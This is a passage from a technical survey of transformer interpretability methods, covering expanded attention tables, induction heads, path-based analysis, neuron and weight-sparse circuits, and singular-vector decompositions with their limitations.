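
The tables also exposed an error that would be puzzling from the model's behavior alone. Suppose one head raises "mind" after "keep … in", and "bay" after "keep … at". Both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and the OV table must raise both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". Because the OV table does not depend on the current token, the same head also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors. This is probably the best example of the method's value, because researchers can derive a specific mistake from the weights and explain it.

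Most of the heads in the one-layer model seemed to be copying, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's score. To detect this automatically, the researchers used the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix M = W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens that M maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the combination raises its scores. Random matrices have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones on average, and many complex ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the tables.

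The test can mislead when the eigenvectors are not orthogonal. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and

M = [[−1, −4], [2, 5]].

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, both positive. But the upper left entry is −1, so attending to the first token lowers that token's own score. This could not happen if the eigenvectors were orthogonal, but they are only about 18 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that positive eigenvalues still mean copying on average, since a matrix's eigenvalues and its diagonal entries have the same sum. They treat the statistic as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. That seems right for counting copying heads, but researchers making a claim about a particular token still have to check that token's diagonal entry.

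In two-layer models, the expansion of the attention scores explained how certain heads repeat earlier text. These induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that it will come next. If a vocabulary splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", then at a later "D" the head attends to the earlier "urs" and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. This depends on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, so the stream at "urs" contains a record that "D" came before. Through K-composition, the second-layer head uses that record to compute its key at "urs", which matches the query at the later "D".

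If this account is right, the head's OV table should copy, and the term of its attention score that passes through the previous-token head, W_E^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E, should match each token with itself. Both tables had strongly positive eigenvalues for all the induction heads. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary language statistics could not help. The eigenvalue check isn't circular, because a large amount of K-composition does not by itself force the eigenvalues to be positive.

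One figure in the original work needed correction because the software for handling the matrices had reordered a product in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not the norm used to measure composition. The corrected figure still showed the K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also showed two induction heads reading from another head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model was somewhat less simple than it had first appeared.

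### Measuring which paths matter

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much the virtual attention heads contributed in the two-layer model. An experimenter can't simply set a virtual head to zero, because the model never computes its output separately. Their procedure runs the model several times with the recorded attention patterns:

1. In the first of these runs, save each head's output but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
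2. In the next run, add the saved outputs in place of the new ones, which brings in the single-head paths. Save the new outputs.
3. Repeat with the outputs saved last time. Paths through two heads now reach the logits too.

The drop in loss from one run to the next measures the marginal contribution of paths of each length. Paths through two heads, called virtual heads, had only a small effect, and among the single-head paths, those through second-layer heads deserved the most attention. An analyst can therefore ignore the 144 two-head terms, out of 169 in this model's logits, with little effect on the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

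The result applies only to V-composition, because the frozen patterns already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition. A previous-token head may contribute little to the logits directly and still be essential, since the induction heads can't attend to the right position without it. Ranking paths by their terms in the logits would miss the head's importance.

### Applying the idea to full language models

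Later researchers still used paths as units of analysis but stopped trying to list them all. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) expresses a hypothesis about where a behaviour comes from as a set of paths, and tests it by intervening on them. These hypotheses can involve anything from a single neuron to a range of layers. The paper uses the method to refine the account of induction heads in an attention-only model and to test a hypothesis about a behaviour of GPT-2. The method identifies which paths matter but doesn't explain what they compute.

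*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced communication between GPT-2's heads on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. It built a graph where each edge is a direct causal effect of an earlier head on a later head's attention scores. In general, the paths it found also affected the model's ability to do the task. So heads do compose in a real language model with MLP layers, at least on one narrow task.

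Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the token tables to every weight matrix of GPT-2 medium, including those of the MLP layers. The obstacle is that the stream in a later layer no longer consists of token embeddings. Their solution starts from a matrix E' for which W_E E' is the identity. Multiplying a stream vector x by W_E^T gives one number per vocabulary token, x̂ = W_E^T x, and E'^T recovers x from x̂. Substituting this into an attention score gives

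x_i^T W_QK x_j = x̂_i^T (E' W_QK E'^T) x̂_j,

so the matrix in the middle is again a table of token pairs. A neuron's output weights become a list of scores for tokens, as do its input weights.

With an exact E', this is an identity, apart from the biases and layer normalisation, which Dar and colleagues ignore. In practice, they replace E' with W_E^T, so the recovery is no longer exact. They chose readability over exactness because a person can read only the few highest-scoring tokens out of some 50,000, and with the usual exact E', those few tokens represent the vector badly.

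Their experiments give partial support. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews by sentiment, and the changes in its weights projected onto words that express opinions of films. They matched corresponding layers of two separately trained copies of BERT, an older language model, by projecting both onto their shared vocabulary, without first estimating a rotation between them. They also transferred a trained sentiment classifier into a different model through the vocabulary. Only 30 per cent of the transfers reached 70 per cent accuracy on film reviews without further training, where guessing would give about 50. Even that is hard to explain if the projection carries no information.

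Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extends the freezing of attention patterns to the other nonlinear operations by fixing, for a given text, the divisor in each normalisation and part of each activation function. The Swish function, for example, is z · sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1. At z = 2 the sigmoid is about 0.88 and the output about 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid at this value leaves a linear function, about 0.88z, which equals Swish exactly at z = 2. Using the ordinary derivative instead would give the wrong output, because the slope of Swish there is about 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18.

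With everything frozen, the model's final vector becomes a sum of one matrix per input token times that token's embedding:

y = J_1 x_1 + … + J_n x_n.

Golden computed these matrices for models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The reconstruction error was about one part in a million with 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand with 16-bit. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main output directions corresponded to tokens such as "bridge" and "most". In the early layers, the directions did not decode to anything intelligible.

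However, the matrices are valid only for the text that produced them. In the Swish example, the frozen function gives −1.76 at z = −2, where the true output is about −0.24. Each matrix also sums all the paths from one input token to the output, which avoids handling a huge number of paths separately but makes them impossible to tell apart.

Exactness on a single input is also weak evidence. For any nonzero x and any y, the matrix y x^T / (x · x) maps x to y, but it contains no information about how a model got from one to the other. Golden's matrices are more constrained because they follow the model's operations, but they still depend on choices, such as which part of a SwiGLU layer to freeze. Golden freezes the gate value. Freezing the up value and the sigmoid inside the gate instead would give a generally different linear map that is equally exact on the same input.

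### Tables too large to read

For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 24 such tables in addition to the direct path. Their size makes them hard to read, but computing with them is manageable because each head's tables have rank at most 64, and about 6.4 million numbers are enough to generate each one. For instance, the eigenvalues of M are those of the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O plus zeros, so researchers can compute them without building the full table.

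Elhage and colleagues concede that they understand the one-layer model only in the way one understands a huge linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is fully understood, but there is too much content for anyone to hold in mind. They hoped that decomposing the tables further would summarise them, and this hope is the starting point for the proposals to divide the products into smaller parts.

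QK entries are also hard to compare across current tokens. Adding the same constant to all of a current token's scores doesn't change the softmax output, so a larger entry for one current token than for another doesn't necessarily mean that the first attends more strongly.

*One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* disputes the skip-trigram summary itself. Attention weights must sum to one, so more attention to one source leaves less for the others. Suppose a head gives source A a score of 0 and source B a score of 3, and ignores everything else. When only A is present, it receives all of the attention, but when B is present too, A's share falls to about 5 per cent. The effect of A therefore depends on which other tokens the text contains, and no list of independent three-token rules captures that. In the discussion of the post, one of the framework's authors accepted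 that running the model on real text is more than a convenience, because it can help separate useful mechanisms from quirks. The objection doesn't affect the equations, which already include the softmax, but it does count against reading the two tables as a list of rules.

### Operations that stop the expansion

MLP layers contain about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, not counting the embeddings, and their activation function prevents anyone from multiplying through them. The reply from Elhage and colleagues is to expand as far as the neurons and start again on the other side. In a one-layer model, the inputs to the neurons are

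(I ⊗ W_in W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_in W_OV^h W_E) t,

so one table gives the effect of the current token on each neuron, and another gives the effect of each token that a head attends to. After the activation function, W_U W_out gives each neuron's direct effect on the logits. Neurons thus become endpoints of paths alongside tokens. This works well only if individual neurons can be interpreted, and the researchers reported limited success in finding such neurons. They estimated that their methods could account for less than a third of a normal model's parameters, because many attention heads interact with the MLP layers.

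Normalisation is a milder obstacle. Elhage and colleagues treat the division that remains after folding as a variable weight on the paths that pass through it. They admit that paths through different layers carry different weights and are hard to compare.

Some neurons appear to work mainly through the division in the final normalisation. Wu, Gurnee and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which write into directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero, so their direct effect on the logits is minimal. But they make the stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident. An analyst who freezes the divisor and ranks paths by their contribution to the logits would attribute almost no effect to these neurons, even though the contributions would still sum exactly to the logits.

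### Terms that mislead on their own

Training constrains only the sum of the paths, so individual terms can be large and cancel each other. For example, if a head always attends to the current token, its attention matrix is the identity, and its term, like the direct path, is a table from the current token to logits. The two tables affect the logits only through their sum, so one can contain a large pattern that the other removes.

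*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* examined a trained four-layer transformer in which later heads consistently remove what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output by the unembedding, which measures only its direct path, so it credits the earlier head with an effect that later heads largely undo. Elhage and colleagues had already suspected that some heads and neurons clear space in the stream this way. Analysts can account for the removal by including the paths that run through the later heads, but they have to know that those paths matter.

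The most detailed test so far is Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP but no normalisation or biases, so that every path would be a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wide, sparsely active layer trained to imitate it, and used the transcoder's features as path endpoints. Multiplying everything out turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. With an added term for the transcoder's error, these weights reproduce the original model.

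Many large virtual weights were useless or harmful. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to the narrow residual stream, which forces many connections to share the same dimensions. But the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text did raise the scores of appropriate Chinese characters.

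They also found a clear case of cancellation in a feature that is active on line breaks in code. The feature seemed to depend strongly on position through its direct path, but its input through attention offset this almost perfectly, with a slope of −0.993 between the two. Looking at either path alone would make the feature seem much more sensitive to position than it is.

Turner and colleagues estimated how much each virtual weight changed the model's output on real text. Removing the 70 per cent with the smallest effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the usual unit of prediction error), compared with a total loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. But when they kept just 1 per cent, about as many weights as the original model has, the model performed much worse. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of the virtual weights had a helpful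 average effect, which suggests that even a better ranking would leave many weights that matter. Turner and colleagues blame the choice of tokens and transcoder features as endpoints, and suspect that the same model would need far fewer connections with better endpoints.

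## The case for the model's own heads and neurons

Multiplying out a model's matrices does not determine where the paths should begin and end. The simplest choice is to use the MLP neurons and attention heads already in the architecture. The main argument for this choice is that the nonlinear functions act on each neuron or head separately, so researchers cannot mix two neurons or two heads the way they can mix the coordinates of a query.

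If two neurons with a ReLU activation function receive the inputs 1 and −1, they output 1 and 0. If we first rotate the input pair (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The output therefore depends on which two axes ReLU acts on. The same is true of GELU.

Softmax separates attention heads for a similar reason. Averaging two heads' scores doesn't average their attention. Suppose one head scores two source tokens 4 and 0, and another scores both 0. The first token gets 98 per cent of the attention in the first head and 50 per cent in the second, an average of 74 per cent. A head that used the average scores, 2 and 0, would give it 88 per cent. Within a head, softmax acts only on the finished scores, so the 64 coordinates of a query are still arbitrary and the natural unit is the whole head.

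A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or training singles out. It is not necessarily interpretable. The activation function makes a model's concepts somewhat more likely to align with its neurons, but only experiments can show how closely they do.

### An MLP as a sum over neurons

Write w_i^T for the i-th row of W_in and v_i for the i-th column of W_out. Leaving out biases, the output of an MLP layer is

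MLP(x) = Σ_i GELU(w_i · x) v_i.

In GPT-2 small the sum has 3,072 terms, each a fixed direction v_i multiplied by one number, the neuron's activation. This reading of the MLP goes back to Geva and colleagues' *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), which compared w_i to a key that matches patterns in the text and v_i to a value that favours certain next tokens. In a SwiGLU model the activation is a product of two numbers, but the sum has the same form.

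The sum over an MLP's neurons is exact, like the sum of 64 rank-one terms for an OV matrix. But it is much less arbitrary, because the GELU between W_in and W_out prevents an analyst from mixing the terms.

### Special axes in the residual stream

Rotating the residual stream leaves a model's output unchanged, so we would expect a typical feature to spread over many of the stream's coordinates, with none standing out.

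Trained models don't look like this. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in the test text.

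They measured the effect with kurtosis. For entries that average zero, this is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean squared value. If features point in random directions, the entries of a stream vector should resemble draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 1,279 entries of size 1 and a single entry of size 20 has a kurtosis of about 73. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but randomly rotating them lowered it to almost exactly 3.

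LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers because it treats the coordinates separately, but replacing it with a version that works identically in any rotated basis did not remove them. Rounding error was another possible cause, but rotating all the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss. The researchers then trained new models with fixed random rotations at every read from the stream and every write to it. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but appeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used for computation. When each read and write had its own rotation, only small traces of the outliers remained. Both models performed about as well as the original.

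This left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales the update to each weight by that weight's own gradient history, so its behaviour depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. A later post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters and found no privileged basis when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. This supports the explanation well, though only at a small scale.

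The residual stream of an ordinary trained model has special axes, but they are probably a side effect of the optimiser. Models trained without such axes performed equally well, which is a reason not to assume that a large coordinate represents a concept.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for a particular behaviour. Many researchers considered neurons too hard to interpret and built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are wide layers trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, Transluce, 2026) argued that earlier comparisons had used the wrong neurons. Those comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, after W_out had already mixed the activations. These coordinates are in the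 basis of the residual stream, where no activation function is applied to each coordinate separately.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "like" than to "likes". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. The kept neurons form a circuit, which is faithful if it preserves the difference and complete if setting only its neurons to their averages removes the difference.

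Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. A better ranking method closed the remaining gap to SAE features. It freezes the nonlinear operations for each input, much as Golden did, and uses gradients of the resulting linear model. Using this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at every token position. Unlike SAE features, neurons are part of the model itself, so there is no reconstruction error to explain.

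The connections between the neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the best method kept about 100,000 edges to reach just over 80 per cent faithfulness. Two hundred neurons may be few enough to study one by one, but a graph with 100,000 edges is too large to read. These circuits also include only the MLP layers, and the attention layers still run outside them.

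The researchers also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They then rescaled the activations of each group, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is strong evidence that some individual neurons have recognisable functions, but weaker evidence about the whole circuit, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and left out the other 234.

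### Training models to have readable parts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training to make the model's own units easier to interpret. After each training step, their procedure sets all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They trained the models on Python code and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks.

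Weight sparsity also makes more of the coordinates meaningful. A general rotation of the residual stream or of a head's query coordinates would make zero weights nonzero, and only changes such as reordering and rescaling preserve the zeros. The researchers can therefore treat single stream coordinates and single query, key or value channels as units, which would make little sense in an ordinary model.

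Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training distribution. One circuit decides whether a string should close with a single or a double quote, and uses 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the final token attends to the opening quote.
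3. The same head uses the second neuron's output as its value, and copies the type of quote to the final token.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges in total, so most of these edges are not needed for the task. A person could still plausibly check all 41.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, and they don't expect sparse models to match frontier models. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

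They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones, by training a sparse model together with linear maps between its activations and those of an existing dense model. Changing the sparse model's quote-type coordinate and mapping that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output a single quote. This is promising but preliminary, since they tested only two such interventions on a small model.

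Researchers also disagree about whether the small circuits show how the sparse models really work. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the activations outside a circuit with their averages is a weak test. A stricter test would replace them with activations from other texts, since a truly irrelevant part could take any of its usual values. In early results, Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass.

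In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single MLP weight has a describable function over the whole training distribution, rather than on chosen tasks. They set each weight to zero in turn, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those tokens. For one weight, the function checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

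To test a description, they remove the weight everywhere, then restore it only where the described function applies. This must undo at least 75 per cent of the rise in loss caused by removing the weight. For example, if removal raises the loss by 0.0004, restoring the weight at the described positions must reduce that increase to 0.0001 or less. Restoring it at all the other positions instead must undo no more than 25 per cent, and the description may cover at most half of the text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on text not used to write the descriptions. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten samples.

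| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, from Drori | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, from Drori | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training text. Sparse training raised the stricter rate from 1.5 to 9.6 per cent. An abstract on the ICML website, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which match the more lenient column. The 2026 paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent, which matches neither column.

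Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their pass rates as a lower bound, because the Python functions can express only simple conditions on the tokens. A weight that depends on whether a phrase refers to a person would fail even if its function were clear. The test is also limited because it establishes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

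### Units with more than one function

The oldest objection to using neurons as units of analysis is that many respond to several unrelated concepts. If two concepts are rare and hardly ever occur together, one neuron can help represent both, and later layers can use other neurons to tell which is present. This lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them. The sum over neurons remains exact, but its terms no longer correspond to single concepts.

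Weight sparsity reduces this problem but does not remove it. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes in the quote circuit had the same meaning across the training distribution but others did not, and that in more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in one of the sparse models that appeared to detect numbers. Its nine input weights had different functions, including some for one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers, so the label "detects digits" was too coarse.

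The objection also limits the Llama result, because a test on sentences about subjects and verbs may never involve a neuron's other functions, so a circuit can look clean just because the test is narrow. Arora and colleagues reply that learned features have problems too, such as one concept splitting into several features, and that researchers should get as far as they can with the neuron basis first. That seems a reasonable argument for including neurons in every comparison, but it doesn't establish that neurons are the right units.

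Heads raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a single head can have several functions and several heads can share a function. Some researchers respond by training sparse replacements for attention layers. Others learn a new way to divide the weights into parts, which can span several heads.

### What a single component can reveal

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) object to interpreting any component in isolation. They studied Dyck languages with limited nesting depth, whose strings are correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". To predict the next closing bracket, a model must know the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, so one might expect a head to attend to that bracket.

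Their first theorem shows that it need not. It assumes a two-layer transformer whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket, a second-layer normalisation with no lower limit on its divisor, and the lowest possible squared error on texts of every length. Let a and b be the first layer's outputs for the opening and closing brackets of a matched pair, and let p and q be its outputs for any two closing brackets from which the head attends. As long as every bracket's value survives the normalisation, the model must satisfy

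(p − q)^T W_QK (a − b) = 0.

The gap between the scores of two matched brackets must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Their values can then cancel, so that only the unmatched brackets affect the prediction. Uniform attention meets this condition because all the gaps are zero, and the paper proves that a model with uniform attention can solve the task.

The researchers also trained two-layer models with one head each, which reached at least 97 per cent accuracy. Attention patterns from models with different random starting weights had an average squared difference of 2.20, almost as large as the 2.85 between random patterns.

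Their separate theorem about weight matrices does not involve brackets. It concerns any two transformers with L layers, two-layer ReLU MLPs, and weight matrices that never lengthen a vector, and a wider transformer with 4L layers and weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. For any one matrix in the wider transformer, there are, with high probability, two ways to set some of the model's weights to zero so that one result approximates the first original transformer and the other approximates the second, on inputs of bounded size, but the chosen matrix is identical in both. The proof drops the unembedding and adds an adjustable bypass around the normalisation. It works because only half of the layers have to do the computation. The other half pass their input along and can be at any depth, including where the chosen matrix is.

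This shows what is possible in networks pruned for the purpose, but not that training produces such networks. It also gives no reason to prefer other units over heads and neurons, because the singular vectors of the chosen matrix would also be identical in both models. Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict work that reconstructs whole circuits.

A circuit from Gao and colleagues illustrates the difference. Their model must determine whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. The head that counts the brackets attends almost uniformly to the whole text, so its attention pattern shows nothing about brackets. But its value channel is active on opening brackets, so the head outputs their average frequency, and a second head detects whether this is high enough to indicate a nested list. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would lower the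 average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

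## The case for singular vectors

An attention head can have several functions, but the architecture offers no smaller unit inside it, because the 64 coordinates of its value vectors are arbitrary. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard mathematical tool for dividing a matrix further. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

The reading directions v_k are orthonormal, and so are the writing directions u_k. The singular values σ_k are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. For an input x, the k-th term takes the component of x along v_k, multiplies it by σ_k, and writes the result along u_k.

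A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways, and SVD picks one by a fixed rule, without any training or text. For W_OV, the result doesn't depend on how the product splits into W_O and W_V. If the residual stream rotates, the singular vectors rotate with it. Keeping the r terms with the largest singular values also gives the closest matrix of rank r, measured by squared differences between entries. These properties don't guarantee that the model uses the singular vectors as its own directions.

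### Reading directions as words

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI company Conjecture, popularised a simple way of interpreting singular vectors. For an attention head, it has four steps:

1. Multiply W_O by W_V and take the SVD of the product.
2. Multiply a writing direction u_k by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Read the highest-scoring tokens and look for a common theme. Do the same for −u_k, since flipping the signs of u_k and v_k together leaves the term unchanged.
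4. To remove the direction from the model, subtract σ_k u_k v_k^T from the matrix.

The same steps work for the writing directions of an MLP's W_out and the reading directions of its W_in, because both are vectors in the residual stream.

"The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable" mainly studies GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. One late attention head had separate singular vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. A head's first singular vector usually gave only very common words. Random matrices gave no themes, so the themes aren't produced by the decomposition alone. The method worked much less well on QK matrices.

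Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions of the W_in matrices by hand, counting one as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted a theme. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and it identified a theme in about 70 to 80 per cent of them. Later layers were easier to interpret by both methods. But directions in the middle of the ranking were more often interpretable when labelled by hand, while GPT-3's labels showed no such pattern, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

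The edits had specific effects. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the "fire" direction from one head lowered that word's probability far more than removing the head's other directions did. Removing its "ice" direction raised the probability of "fire". A single edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, though, because other layers seemed to do similar work.

A readable list of tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. Latent semantic analysis, an old search technique, also produces readable topics by applying SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. The token list shows what a direction would add to the output, but not when the head uses that direction.

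### When singular vectors are unique

The singular values of a matrix are always unique. The singular vectors for nonzero singular values are unique only if those values all differ, and even then you can flip the signs of both vectors in a pair. If two of the values are equal, applying the same rotation to their two reading directions and their two writing directions gives an equally valid SVD.

Nearly equal singular values cause trouble too. Compare

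[[1.01, 0], [0, 0.99]] and [[1, 0.01], [0.01, 1]].

Suppose two matrices both have singular values 1.01 and 0.99. The first has singular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are 45 degrees away. Yet for any input of length one, their outputs differ by at most about 0.014. A little extra training could easily change a weight matrix by that much and give an analyst very different directions to interpret.

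A reader raised this objection to Millidge and Black, whose plot seemed to show many nearly equal singular values. They replied that the plot was misleading because it included the values beyond rank 64, which are essentially zero and made the others look bunched together on a logarithmic scale. A corrected plot showed the 64 meaningful values falling roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with none very close to its neighbours.

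This answers the objection for the large singular values, but less well for the small ones. Suppose the values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from about 10 down to 0.6. Each is then about 4 per cent smaller than the one before, so the gap between the two smallest is only about 0.03. Changing the matrix by 0.3 per cent of its largest singular value could be enough to mix the last few directions.

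### How SVD depends on the measure of length

SVD finds unit vectors at right angles to each other, so it needs an inner product to define length and angle. People usually choose the dot product, but the dot product depends on the coordinates.

The learned gain in GPT-2's normalisation, which analysts usually fold into the next matrix, provides an example. Suppose the gain triples the second coordinate, and the next matrix is

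W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

Its top reading direction is (1, 1)/√2, at 45 degrees. Folding in the gain gives

W diag(1, 3) = [[2, 3], [1, 6]],

whose top reading direction is about (0.27, 0.96). This direction applies to the vector before the gain, so the two are not yet comparable. The second coordinate is three times as large after the gain, so the same reading has coefficients of 0.27 and 0.96/3 = 0.32 there. That is a direction of about 50 degrees. The top writing direction also moves, from 45 to about 60 degrees, although the output coordinates have not changed at all.

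The versions before and after folding compute the same function, but their SVDs have different components. In the extreme case, an analyst can make every singular value of any invertible matrix equal to 1 by defining the length of an input as the ordinary length of its output.

The normalisation divides by the vector's ordinary length before applying the gain, so the model itself uses the dot product in those coordinates. This is an argument for folding the gain into the weights before computing singular vectors. That dot product is a reasonable convention for the residual stream, but two directions of equal length are not necessarily equally important to the model's computation.

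No such convention exists for the neurons of a SwiGLU layer. Their scale is arbitrary, and rescaling some of them generally changes the singular vectors of both the "up" matrix and W_out.

### Proposals for a better inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a "causal inner product" in 2023. Applying an invertible matrix to the model's final vectors and undoing it in the unembedding leaves every token score the same, so the scores alone don't determine the angles between directions. They therefore required concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, to have orthogonal directions. With some further assumptions, this leads to

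⟨a, b⟩ = a^T C^-1 b,

where a and b are directions in the space of unembedding vectors and C is the covariance matrix of those vectors over the vocabulary. They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B and found that the directions for most pairs of freely varying concepts were close to orthogonal.

For vectors the model writes to the stream, the matching inner product uses C instead of C^-1. The squared length of such a vector is then the variance of the token scores it adds, which seems a sensible measure of importance in the last layer. This measure is less suitable for an early head, whose output may matter mainly because later heads read it.

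In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed the Local Interaction Basis, a set of coordinates computed from the model's behaviour on data. The method drops directions in which the activations barely vary, aligns the remaining ones with the singular vectors of the derivatives between neighbouring layers, and scales each by its importance for later computation. On a modular addition model and on image classifiers, it found more relevant features than principal component analysis, which uses only variance, and the features interacted more sparsely. On language models, it did not substantially improve interpretability or sparsity. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form was not applicable to large language models.

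A theorem by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, explains how the data affects the singular vectors of a QK matrix. They assume that each token's vector is a sum of features, and that the head should attend only when feature x_1 is in the query token and feature y_1 is in the key token. After training, the QK matrix has rank one, and its query-side singular vector is proportional to

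Σ_X^-1 x_1,

where Σ_X is the sum of x x^T over all the features in query tokens. The key side has the same form.

For example, let the query features be x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives the direction (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to x_2 because the head has to detect x_1 without responding to x_2. This direction is about 37 degrees away from x_1, so an analyst who took the singular vector for the feature itself would be wrong by that angle. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X recovers x_1, but that requires knowing how the features are distributed, which the QK matrix alone doesn't determine.

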